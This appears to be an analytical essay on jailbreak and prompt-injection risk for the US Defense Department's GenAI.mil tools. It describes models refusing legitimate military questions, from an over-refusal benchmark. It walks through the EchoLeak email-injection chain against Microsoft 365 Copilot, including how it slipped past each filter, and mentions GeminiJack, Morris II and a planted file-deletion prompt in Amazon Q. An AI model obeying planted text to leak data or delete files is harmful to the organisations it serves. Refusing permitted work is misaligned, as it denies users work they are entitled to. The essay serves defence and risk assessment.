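# Whether jailbreaks matter for language-model tools used only by cleared defense personnel

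## What a jailbreak is, and why vetted users seem to make it unimportant

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce or do something its safeguards should make it refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they write text in response to text. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer. People have looked for wordings that get around these refusals since chatbots became available to the public. Developers therefore employ red teams, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, to find such wordings first.

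That work makes most sense for a public chatbot, which anyone can open and whose developer rarely knows who is typing. Since December 2025, the United States Defense Department (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has offered the same kind of model to its own staff on its own network. Users need a government identity card to get in, and the Department knows who types each prompt. Jailbreaks therefore seem to hardly matter there, and testers would do better to spend their time on insiders who misuse data and outsiders who plant text for the tool to read. That conclusion is partly right, but how far it holds depends on the tool and its users.

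### Who writes the hostile text

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection because both end with a model doing something it should not. They differ in who supplies the hostile text. In a jailbreak, the user writes or chooses it. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A poisoned input is a document, message or web page that carries such instructions or planted falsehoods. The user is usually the victim of a poisoned input and may never see the hostile text.

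A sergeant who copies a jailbreak from an internet forum and pastes it into the chat window is still jailbreaking the tool, because he chose the text for what it does. If he instead asks the tool to summarise a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions, the attack is a prompt injection, even though he typed the request himself and meant it.

A background check on users bears only on jailbreaks, not on prompt injection, because whoever writes a poisoned input never logs in. Defense tools do read text written by such outsiders. When it launched its platform, the War Department (2025) advertised both retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up passages in documents and gives them to the model along with the question, and answers that draw on Google Search. People who have not been vetted can write the web pages that a search returns. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft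 365 Copilot, made prompt injection possible with a single email from outside.

### Refusals, filters, rules and access control

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output or action, and there are several layers of them. The innermost is the trained refusal, which the developer creates by giving the model many examples of requests it should decline and rewarding it for declining them. The resulting tendency to refuse depends partly on wording, so a request that fails in one form may succeed in another, and most jailbreaks exploit this.

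A filter is a separate program that reads the prompt before the model gets it, or the answer before the user does, and blocks content it classifies as harmful. Because it is separate, it can block an answer that the model has produced, and the organisation that runs the platform can adjust it without retraining the model. Usage rules are terms in a contract or policy that tell people what they may use the tool for. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that a green banner on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform, reminds users what they may and may not share. The banner cannot block misuse, so any effect it has depends on people wanting to keep their accounts and their jobs.

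The models on GenAI.mil have safeguards "at the model and platform level" to support all lawful uses, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. These are probably trained refusals and filters. The goal of supporting all lawful uses suggests a different aim from that of a consumer product, whose developer has to plan for the worst possible user.

Access control, by contrast, determines which files each person may open based on identity and permissions, regardless of how a request is worded. If the software behind a chatbot searches only files the user could open herself, a jailbreak can't reveal the others, because the model never receives them. A jailbreak of a well-built internal tool therefore yields less than people tend to imagine.

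An important exception is a tool that has wider permissions than the person using it, for instance because whoever set it up connected it to a whole shared drive. The model's refusal may then be the only thing keeping the user from data they aren't authorized to see, and a jailbreak would be a breach of access. The right fix is to narrow the tool's permissions rather than make the refusal harder to get around, because refusals can't reliably enforce access limits.

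### GenAI.mil and the people who can log in

The Department opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Before the launch, about 80,000 people in the Department used this kind of AI. Two months after the launch, the platform had passed one million unique users, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* put the figure at 1.3 million five months after launch, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly 1.7 million at the start of July.

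The September figures conflict. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a conference on September 22 that 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day". A day later the Department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports much the same. The platform cannot have had more users in one week than it has had in total. Mazol's total matches the July one, so he may have been quoting an old number, or Stanley may have been counting something looser than distinct people. Either way, the platform has well over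 a million users. Three million is the number of people allowed to use it, although OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gave it as the number who do.

Gemini was the only model available until August 31, 2026, when the Department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's Starshield AI. Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to be added, but a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract ended that plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

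Users also build agents, which are models set up with instructions, files and tools to carry out a task with little supervision. Harper reports that a senior official announced a figure of 100,000 agents in the spring; the figure in the War Department's May release is "hundreds of thousands". ChatGPT Mil adds custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user configures for a recurring job (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Vincent mentions travel forms as one such job. Agents widen what a jailbreak can involve, because a user may get an agent to take an action it should refuse, whereas a plain chatbot can only produce text.

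The Department grades cloud systems by impact level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Every tool on GenAI.mil is at level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for systems that store and process sensitive but unclassified data. Much of that data is controlled unclassified information, the government's term for material that is not secret but that officials must still protect. Level 6 covers data up to secret, and level 7 covers more restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). An impact level describes the system and gives no direct information about its users.

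According to Lopez's launch report, access is limited to personnel who have a common access card, the Department's standard identity card, and are on its nonclassified network. In his message to the workforce, Hegseth named military personnel, civilians and contractors. Access does not require a security clearance, which is a decision that a person may see classified information up to some level and is a higher credential than the card.

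A Common Access Card requires less vetting than a security clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DoD Investigative and Adjudicative Guidance for Issuing the Common Access Card (CAC)* (2014), the minimum for a final decision is a National Agency Check with Inquiries, which combines a search of government records with written questions to people such as past employers. An applicant can get an interim card earlier, on a favourable fingerprint check, once the Department has submitted the paperwork for the full investigation. After that investigation, the Department need not investigate the holder again unless national security or suitability rules for the holder's position require it. Foreign nationals who work for the Department can also hold a card. Those overseas must wait for a completed investigation, while those who have lived in the United States for three years may receive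 an interim card.

Contractors go through the same background investigation as other card holders, according to DoD's *Getting Your Common Access Card (CAC)*. They also need a sponsor to start the process, and they must return the card when the contract ends.

Many GenAI.mil users hold clearances because their jobs require them, but the platform doesn't require one, so "cleared users" doesn't describe its users as a group. The term does fit users of tools on classified networks, where a person needs both a clearance at the network's level and need-to-know. Need-to-know means that even people with the right clearance may see a document only if their work requires it.

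Such tools are coming, and some may already be in place. The Department announced on May 1 that eight companies would deploy their technology at levels 6 and 7, according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. In September, Mazol still described taking frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks, and to the more tightly held special access programs, as a future step. At the end of October the Department published an order for a study of how to bring commercial AI and cloud services onto classified networks, as reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. One question for the study is how vendors will get accounts and authorisation there. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), however, describes models as already deployed on those networks.

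### Why a vetted workforce seems to settle the matter

The case for discounting jailbreaks is strongest for a tool on the secret network whose users all hold clearances. A security officer in charge of such a tool could reason as follows.

The government has already assessed whether these people can be trusted, and it continues to check. In a memo urging similar treatment for AI models, Pistillo and colleagues write that officials judge people with access to classified information against common guidelines, vet them continuously, and monitor user activity on all classified government networks. For the monitoring requirement, the memo cites standards issued in 2012 by the National Insider Threat Task Force, a government body.

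Monitoring is especially effective against jailbreaking because jailbreaking usually takes several tries. A stranger on a public chatbot can try a thousand wordings and risk only losing an account. On a monitored network, each failed attempt is logged under the user's name, and a run of refused requests on one subject is very conspicuous. A cleared person who is caught can lose their clearance, and with it their career, and can go to prison.

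Vetted users also seem to have little to gain from a jailbreak. Public chatbots refuse to explain certain things because the person asking may not know them. A weapons engineer already knows them and has better sources nearby than a chatbot. The files that cleared people open in their normal work are mostly far more dangerous than anything a chatbot would refuse to provide, so someone who had turned against the organisation would copy those files rather than jailbreak a chatbot. If they wanted public information, they could get it from a public model at home, where the Department would not log the request.

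The reasoning is good, and close to decisive for a specialist working in his own field on a monitored network. It is weaker the further a case is from that one. The monitoring that Pistillo and colleagues cite covers classified networks, but GenAI.mil runs on an unclassified one. The card still ties a session to a person there, so a record can exist, but it deters misuse only if users expect someone to look at it. Users sent tens of millions of prompts in the platform's first five months, according to the War Department's May release. That is too many for people to read, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones, and the value of logging depends mostly on how well it does so.

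The point about knowledge is also weaker than it seems. A payroll clerk with an identity card knows no more about explosives than anyone else. The Department also can't easily claim that its tools add nothing to what its people can do, because its May release promotes them as cutting many tasks "from months to days". MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an Army captain who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force described an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. These figures come from people promoting the tools and concern legitimate work, but if the tools save loyal users that much labour, they would probably save disloyal users some too.

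Finally, vetting looks for disloyalty, crime and unreliability. Many people who try to get round a refusal will have none of these failings and will just be trying to meet a deadline. The definition of insider risk that Pistillo and colleagues quote allows for this by including people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

### Four conditions for harm

The security officer gives three reasons for calm: few users want anything improper, what they could get is worth little to them, and the log would catch them. A user's jailbreak can therefore cause harm only if the user wants something improper, the result is worth something to them, and the log fails to catch them. By definition, a jailbreak only gets past a refusal, so the refusal must also have been what stood in the way.

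1. Motive: someone with a login wants what the model refuses.
2. Barrier: the refusal is what stops them, and they have no easier route to the same thing.
3. Gain: the output adds to what they can already do.
4. Escape from detection: logging neither deters them nor catches them in time.

The conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient. A person may meet all four out of curiosity and then do nothing with the result. Motive means only wanting what the model refused to provide, so an impatient officer can have it just as a spy can. The second condition, gain, is easy to confuse with the third, barrier. Someone may learn something new from the model that a colleague would have explained on request, in which case there is a gain but no barrier.

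Because all four must hold together, their shares multiply. Let *N* be the number of users and *m* the share of them who want something refused. Let *b* be the share of those people whom only the refusal stops, *g* the share of what remains for whom the output adds something, and *e* the share of those whom logging would neither deter nor catch. Then

*H* = *N* × *m* × *b* × *g* × *e*

is the largest number of users in whose hands a working jailbreak could do harm. Nobody has measured these shares, and the following values are invented to show how the formula behaves. Take 1.7 million users, of whom one in ten thousand wants something refused. That is 170 people. If only the refusal stops half of them, 85 remain. If the output helps one in ten of these, and logging misses one in five of the people it helps, *H* comes to 1.7. The same shares in a classified tool with 20,000 users give 0.02.

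A platform's size can offset much of the benefit of vetting. On these numbers, a case on the classified tool would have to be 85 times as damaging as a case on the large platform for the two to carry equal risk. It may well be that damaging, given what classified networks hold, but closer vetting and monitoring should also make *m* and *e* smaller there. If any one factor is close to zero, the whole product is small, so a defender can work on whichever factor is easiest to reduce, which may not be the one refusals affect.

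In practice, these conditions are usually not all met. Suppose a bomb-disposal technician writing a training handout asks the tool how a certain kind of device works. The model declines, and she rewords the question a few times until it answers. This is a jailbreak by any definition, and it meets the first condition, since she wanted what the model refused to give. It doesn't meet the others. Her unit's manuals cover the same material in more detail, so the refusal wasn't keeping the information from her. Her attempts are logged under her name, and she has no reason to hide them. The only real harm was the time she lost to the refusal.

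MeriTalk's report on the Army's tools quotes a hypothetical case in which they hold, from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security vendor Broadcom. Lee imagines an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness trouble in the next 60 days, and the system works out an answer that appears in no single document. Lee's firm sells protection against this sort of thing, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

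In a hypothetical case, a contractor with an identity card but no clearance uses an agent that draws on such data, all of it unclassified. The agent's builder foresaw the problem and added a filter to block any question whose answer would rank units by weakness. The contractor has debts and a buyer for the list. He could not compile the ranking himself from thousands of records before his contract ends, so the filter blocks something he could not otherwise get. On his second try, he finds a wording that gets past it. His session looks like a day's logistics work, and by the time anyone reviews it, he has sold the list and returned his card.

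Better refusal-bypass testing, in which a tester plays the user and tries to get past the refusals, might have found that wording before he did. But limiting the agent to the records his task required might also have left him with nothing to rank, and a reviewer who saw the blocked question the same afternoon could have stopped him before the sale.

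## Poisoned documents: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to take an organisation's confidential data by sending one email to an employee. The employee didn't have to click on anything or make any mistake. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An organisation's Copilot is open only to its own staff, much as GenAI.mil is open only to people with the Department's identity card. That restriction didn't stop the attack, because the attacker never had to use Copilot.

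### How the attack worked

Copilot answers questions by searching the employee's own mailbox, files, team sites and chats for relevant passages. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of how they exploited this. They sent an email containing instructions, which sat in the mailbox like any other. When the user later asked Copilot about something that seemed related, the search returned the email together with internal documents. Following the instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive material in its input and put it into a web address in its answer. The browser contacted that address automatically, which delivered the data to the attacker. Because the model chose the material, the attacker didn't need to know what the organisation had.

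Microsoft's safeguards included a filter that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, another that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited which addresses the page could contact. The researchers found a gap in each. The gap in the first filter is probably the hardest to close, because the email could pass for instructions to the person who received it. Office workers often get emails telling them to gather documents, so a filter strict enough to catch this one would also catch many legitimate ones.

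Copilot could read only what the victim could read, so a user would gain little by jailbreaking it. An injection is still valuable to an outside attacker, who could not otherwise open any of the files the victim could read.

In the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, gives it 7.5. Both ratings describe an attack that works over a network, is not complicated, and requires neither an account nor any action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and include some tampering with data, whereas the database's score covers only the loss of confidentiality.

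Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customer, and the government's assessor recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure. *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), explains that a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image, so Microsoft's assurance is presumably based on its own server records. The case study calls EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a working product, but the theft took place in a demonstration. It also relies heavily on the account of Aim Labs, a company that sells protection against such attacks, so the best independent confirmation that the flaw was real is Microsoft's own entry.

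The researchers reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft had begun to fix it by April, finished in May with a change on its own servers, and published its advisory on June 11, 2025. Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral. This blocks one way for data to leak, but the model still reads text written by outsiders and may still act on it. Within months, a different researcher had told Microsoft about another injection flaw in Copilot that might have exposed emails, Marine Corps Times reported.

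It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves, because the discoverers contradict each other. Ravia writes that, to the best of their knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. A shorter Q&A page, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails, and attributes the exposure to the default configuration. The Q&A page is probably right, since Copilot could not have followed instructions in an email it never read. A defense organisation could make this setting mandatory, but its staff could then no longer ask Copilot about mail from suppliers.

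*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. Like EchoLeak, it started with an email, but it ended with a request to click a link. A well-trained user could have stopped it by declining to click, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

The attack also did not need to get past the model's refusals. The user asked a proper question about her own work, and Copilot is designed to find and compile internal documents. The email would have worked just as well if Microsoft had made the model better at declining dangerous requests. A tester who played the user and tried to get past refusals would not have found the flaw.

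### Why a model takes data for instructions

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, and it writes whatever its training makes likely to come next. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the parts different weight, but this training, like refusal training, produces only a tendency. An outsider's sentence can outweigh the user's if it is worded enough like an instruction.

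Older software had a similar weakness. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types database commands into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that natural language has no fixed structure that software could check the input against. Users also often want the model to follow instructions in a document. For example, a clerk might upload a travel guide and a blank form, and ask the tool to fill in the form by following the guide. The model therefore can't ignore every instruction in a document, and has to work out which ones the user meant it to follow.

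The proposed remedies deal with this in two ways. Some try to improve the model's judgement, for instance by labelling outside text and telling the model not to obey it. Others take the decision away from the model. Reddy and Gujral propose that software should never put outsiders' emails into the same prompt as internal documents, and Ravia similarly argues that text from outside the organisation should have no power over data from inside it. Separation is the stronger protection because it holds however persuasive the email is, but it prevents the assistant from comparing a supplier's offer with the unit's budget, which is the sort of task most organisations bought it to do. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" when answering critics of the company's products.

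### What clearances and closed networks stop

Closer vetting of the workforce doesn't stop someone who writes a poisoned input, because that person never logs in. The four conditions for harm also change when an outsider writes the hostile text. The outsider has the motive, so it doesn't help that few users have one. The log records an ordinary question from a loyal employee, and any investigation would start with her.

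Separating the network from the internet helps more. EchoLeak relied on the victim's browser contacting an internet server to get the data out. A secret network has no such connection, so the same attack would have gathered the data but been unable to send it. An attacker would need another way to get the data out, such as a document that the tool drafts and someone later releases to an unclassified system.

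Text still comes in, however, because much of the work on such a network involves reading what adversaries have written. Analysts load captured documents and intercepted messages, whose authors may have expected someone to capture or intercept them. They also use open-source reporting drawn from news sites, social media and other public material. Staff bring files up from less classified networks, where much routine planning and correspondence starts. The checks on those transfers typically look for malicious code and forbidden file types, so harmful instructions written in ordinary sentences can get through.

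An injection can do harm even if no data leaves the network. Suppose an analyst asks a tool on the secret network to summarise 400 pages from a captured laptop, and one page has hidden instructions to leave out a certain village. She gets a fluent summary that omits the village, and the leak alarm doesn't go off. If the tool is an agent that can move files, a hidden instruction might instead make it copy a restricted document into a folder open to the whole headquarters, which breaks need-to-know without crossing any network boundary.

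On a closed network, the attacker can't see the model's answers, so he can't tell whether his wording worked or revise it. But he can test it beforehand on the public products of the same companies that supply the Department. These tests are unreliable because the military versions have different settings and filters, though they are still far better than guessing.

### What outside text GenAI.mil reads

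GenAI.mil takes in outside text in at least two ways. The Navy says users can upload PDF, Word, PowerPoint, plain text and image files and get answers based on them (reported in Edwards, 2026, *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*). Any of those files may have come from a contractor, a foreign partner or a stranger. The Navy also lists a deep research function and "secure web grounding", which means the model's answers draw on web pages.

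"Secure" might mean that outsiders can't see what users search for, that something screens the pages for hostile text, or both. Google's documentation suggests mainly the first. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes a service for regulated customers, including the public sector, whose main promise is that Google does not log their data. The service searches a subset of the pages in Google Search, which Google selects automatically to suit those customers. It updates fast-changing content every six hours and everything else daily. A narrower index makes an attacker's work harder, since a website he set up last week may never enter it, but people outside the Department still write the pages in the index.

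GenAI.mil seems likely to use this service, though that is not certain. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists the service as authorised at impact level 4, one level below GenAI.mil's. The guidance does not yet list Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and answers, as authorised at that level. The filter checks for injections, among other things. The guidance gives its status as "3PAO", short for third-party assessor, and includes instructions for switching it off in level 4 systems. If administrators followed the guidance exactly, the model could read the web while Google's injection filter was off.

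That finding doesn't automatically apply to GenAI.mil. The guidance lists the deep research agent as submitted but not yet authorised at level 4, whereas the Navy describes deep research as part of GenAI.mil, so the platform evidently has its own permissions. It may also have its own filters.

The other two models on the platform may open further routes. When the War Department announced its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI, it promised users real-time insights from X. Its release on the launch of Grok, about eight months later, lists features without mentioning X. If the feed did go live, it would be the most open route on the platform, because anyone with an account can post on X and a post can reach readers within minutes. Vincent reports that ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability", which gives citations and which users can refresh. It presumably searches stored copies of pages.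 Storing a page allows time to inspect it, but a poisoned page that passes inspection remains in the store until the next refresh.

### The warnings from officers and from the Center for Internet Security

Marine Corps Times reported in November 2025 that current and former officers expected adversaries to use injections to steal files, distort public opinion or turn chatbots against users who trust them. In the story, Liav Caspi, who served in the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit and co-founded the firm Legit Security, said a compromised assistant is "like having a spy in your ranks" and could delete records or bias decisions. He doesn't believe anyone can fully prevent injections, and advises organisations to limit what the assistant and its user can access.

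The Army's use of a tool called Ask Sage is partly in line with that advice. The tool lets users restrict which Army data a commercial model can reach, and keeps that data apart from outside sources. The Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for it. Caspi, who is not involved in those contracts, said that an injection there would be like an insider locked in one room.

The warnings are uneven as evidence. Caspi sells security products, and so does the founder of Ask Sage, a former Air Force software chief who told the paper that his company faced frequent Chinese attacks and had stopped them all. The serving soldier named in the story, Andre Slonopas of the Virginia Army National Guard, was confident in the Army's defences and more worried about power plants and factories. He described a September exercise in which an AI attacker beat a team of human defenders by scanning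 networks and creating fake accounts, which is evidence of the speed of automated attacks but has little bearing on injections.

In 2026 the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit whose advice American state and local governments use, published *Prompt Injections: The Inherent Threat to Generative AI*, which Help Net Security summarises in *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. The report agrees with Reddy and Gujral that prompt injection works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, and that targeted training reduces the problem without removing it. It also warns that an injection in a database the assistant consults can persist from one session to the next and reach other programs that use the same database.

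The report's cases include GeminiJack, in which instructions hidden in shared documents or calendar entries made Google's search for businesses send company data to an outside server. Google responded by separating that search product from Gemini Enterprise. According to Google's guidance, Gemini for Government, the first product on GenAI.mil, depends on Gemini Enterprise. Google has dealt with the flaw, and nothing links it directly to GenAI.mil, but it shows that the weakness is not limited to Microsoft. The report also describes Morris II, a worm that spread through an email assistant by making it write further emails containing the same hostile prompt. Most of the report's examples are demonstrations by researchers, but its evidence of exposure is stronger. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily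 work, up from 53% a year earlier.

### How often injections succeed

EchoLeak showed that an injection could work against a major product, but not how often. Ravia reports that the email came up when the researchers asked Copilot about various topics, but gives no success rate. Benchmarks that measure such rates include AgentDojo; WASP, which tests agents that browse the web; and *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests agents connected to online business software. They typically give an agent an ordinary task, plant a hostile instruction in the material it must read, and count how often the agent follows that instruction.

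The resulting percentage depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each email has a probability *p* of working, and the emails succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten emails give the attacker about a 10% chance of success and a hundred give him 63%. A defence that cuts *p* from 10% to 1% forces him to send roughly ten times as many emails for the same chance of success, but emails are almost free to send. The independence assumption somewhat overstates his chances. A filter that catches one email will catch its exact copies, so he has to vary them, and a burst of similar messages may attract attention.

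Still, an injector can risk far more failures than a jailbreaker, because the log records each of the jailbreaker's failed attempts under his name. A failed injection is one more unwanted email from an address that the attacker can abandon. Microsoft told Marine Corps Times that it blocks users who try to exploit injection flaws in Copilot, which deters employees but not outsiders, who have no account to lose.

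The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on what the testers counted as success and whether they used a fixed list of attacks or kept adapting them to the defence, as a real attacker would. A model may follow a hidden instruction and still do no damage, because the tool lacks the necessary permission or the network stops the data from leaving. EchoLeak succeeded only because the email got past every safeguard in turn, so a rate for the model alone would have overstated the danger to a well-configured system. For an agent with broad permissions, the rate at which the model follows hidden instructions could be nearly the same as the rate at which attacks do damage.

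### Whether a model that resists jailbreaks also resists injections

Someone who favours jailbreak testing could object that the distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is artificial. The Center for Internet Security counts a user's attempts to override safeguards as "direct" prompt injection, and Reddy and Gujral include a famous ChatGPT jailbreak among their examples of injection. If both attacks exploit the same weakness, then work on refusals also protects against poisoned documents, and users' loyalty is no reason to cut that work back.

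This argument has some merit. Models learn in training both to refuse dangerous requests and to ignore stray instructions, and both habits can fail when the wording is unusual. A trick that defeats one habit, such as a false claim of authority, may well defeat the other. Training a model to resist a trick in the chat window therefore probably makes the same trick somewhat less effective in an email.

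Refusal nevertheless depends on what a request is for, while resistance to injection depends on who made it. A model could decline every request for help with a weapon and still do whatever an email tells it, provided the email asks for something harmless in itself. EchoLeak was a failure of this kind. Conversely, a model might disregard every instruction in a retrieved document, yet answer a forbidden question when its own user rephrases it.

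Greater skill can even make a model easier to inject. Ravia says the abilities that made the model behind Copilot good at office tasks also made it good at following an attacker's complicated instructions. A newer model may therefore be no harder to inject, even if it is harder to jailbreak because its developer has put more work into refusals.

Testing could show whether models that resist jailbreaks also resist prompt injection. The test would need to compare the success rates of both attacks on the same models, with the same number of attempts, and allow for the models' age, since developers may improve both kinds of resistance in each release for unrelated reasons. The two rates would probably move together when the planted request is one the model would refuse from anybody, and be largely unrelated when the request is routine. Reporting a single injection rate across both kinds of request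 would hide that difference.

In the first kind of case, a refusal can be the last barrier against an outsider. In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, an assistant for programmers, introduced a prompt instructing the agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove data stored in the cloud. Amazon issued a patch two days later. Hostile text like this could also arrive in a web page or a manual. An unsupervised agent with its user's permissions can do all of those things. Once it has accepted the instruction as its user's, only its refusal to do something so destructive can prevent the damage.

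An attacker who expects the model to be reluctant to follow planted instructions can add a jailbreak to the text he plants. A weak refusal then does harm even though the user is loyal, cleared and unaware of the attack. To test for this, a tester would have to put the jailbreak in a document instead of typing it into the chat window as a disobedient user would. Even with such testing, refusals would be a poor safeguard to rely on. The Center for Internet Security recommends giving the assistant only the access its work requires and having a person approve any action that involves sensitive data or runs code. An agent that must ask before deleting anything is safer against a destructive instruction, however well the attacker words it. Approval helps only if the person reads each request, and someone who confirms fifty a day may stop reading them.

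## When the refusal is the fault: a benchmark written by Army veterans

A model sometimes fails by refusing a legitimate request, which researchers call over-refusal. The bomb-disposal technician who reworded her question until the tool answered lost only a few minutes. But when thousands of people meet such refusals, the lost time adds up, and the log that should expose hostile users fills with entries from honest ones.

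*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures on over-refusal of military questions. The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI, which sells language models to the armed forces, and covers tests of 31 public models and three of the company's own.

### How the company built and scored the test

US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the main set of 221 questions without help from AI. The company wanted questions that soldiers often ask and that current models were likely to refuse. It keeps the set private, citing national security, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit it.

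Language models wrote the other two sets. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote one of them, with 1,047 questions in 62 categories, from logistics to nuclear strategy. The researchers call these legitimate queries, but their instructions to the model, given in the appendix, were to write requests that an assistant "should refuse" and that "clearly seek disallowed assistance". A refusal may therefore be the right response to many of them. When the researchers put the questions back to gpt-oss-120b, it refused 98.9%. They concede that this set is often unrealistic and that some questions have no answer. One is about the weaknesses of "the carrier" but doesn't specify which carrier. For the remaining set, three other models wrote variations on the veterans' questions and scored the results, and the researchers kept the best 1,500.

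Software first searched each response for words and phrases that often occur in refusals, such as "i'm unable" or "policy". If it found one, another language model assigned the response to a category. In a refusal, the model declines to respond for reasons of safety or policy. In a deflection, it gives only generalities or changes the subject. A response falls under "lacks info" if the model declined because it didn't know the answer. The researchers counted blank outputs separately, because these probably come from a filter rather than from the model. Everything else counted as an answer, whether or not it was correct.

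When the researchers used the judge without the word search, it marked many full answers as refusals, typically because the violent content triggered its safety training. With both steps in place, three different judges agreed at least 98.6% of the time, so the choice of judge makes little difference. The judges could still share a mistake, however, and the company has not yet compared them with human-labelled responses.

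### From 66.7% to 1.5%

Of the public models, DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese developer, answered the veterans' questions most often, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered them least often. The table gives percentages for these two and seven models that ranked between them. The last column shows how often each model answered the 1,500 variations.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank | Answered, variations |
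|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 86.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.4 | 56.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
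| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 15.2 |

Lack of information explains almost none of the refusals, accounting for less than 1% of any model's responses to the veterans' set. A model's settings can matter as much as its maker. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions in its ordinary mode and 16.6% when set to reason step by step before responding.

Every model in the table answered the variations more often than the originals, and GPT-4.1 answered them nearly four times as often. The models that wrote the variations had instructions to keep each question's topic and complexity and change the details, but they evidently also made the questions milder. The two sets rank the models in much the same order, with a correlation above 0.9, so the test is a reasonable guide to which models refuse more, though the rates themselves depend heavily on who wrote the questions.

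The company's own EdgeRunner 20B answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the OpenAI model it builds on, so training on military material had not reduced its refusals. EdgeRunner Medium, which builds on a model from the French firm Mistral, answered 63.7%. The researchers then removed most refusals from EdgeRunner 20B, which raised its answer rate by 66.5 points and lowered its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2% in relative terms.

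### How often a soldier would meet a refusal

The questions were selected because models were likely to refuse them, so the refusal rates don't describe ordinary use. As a share of all prompts, these refusals equal *q* × *r*, where *q* is the share of prompts that resemble the veterans' questions and *r* is the model's refusal rate on them. If, for illustration, *q* is one in 200, a model that refuses 95% of such questions refuses about one prompt in 210, and a model that refuses 45% refuses about one in 440. Most users would rarely notice, but across 20 million prompts even the lower rate would produce 45,000 refusals, mostly for people whose work involves weapons and violence.

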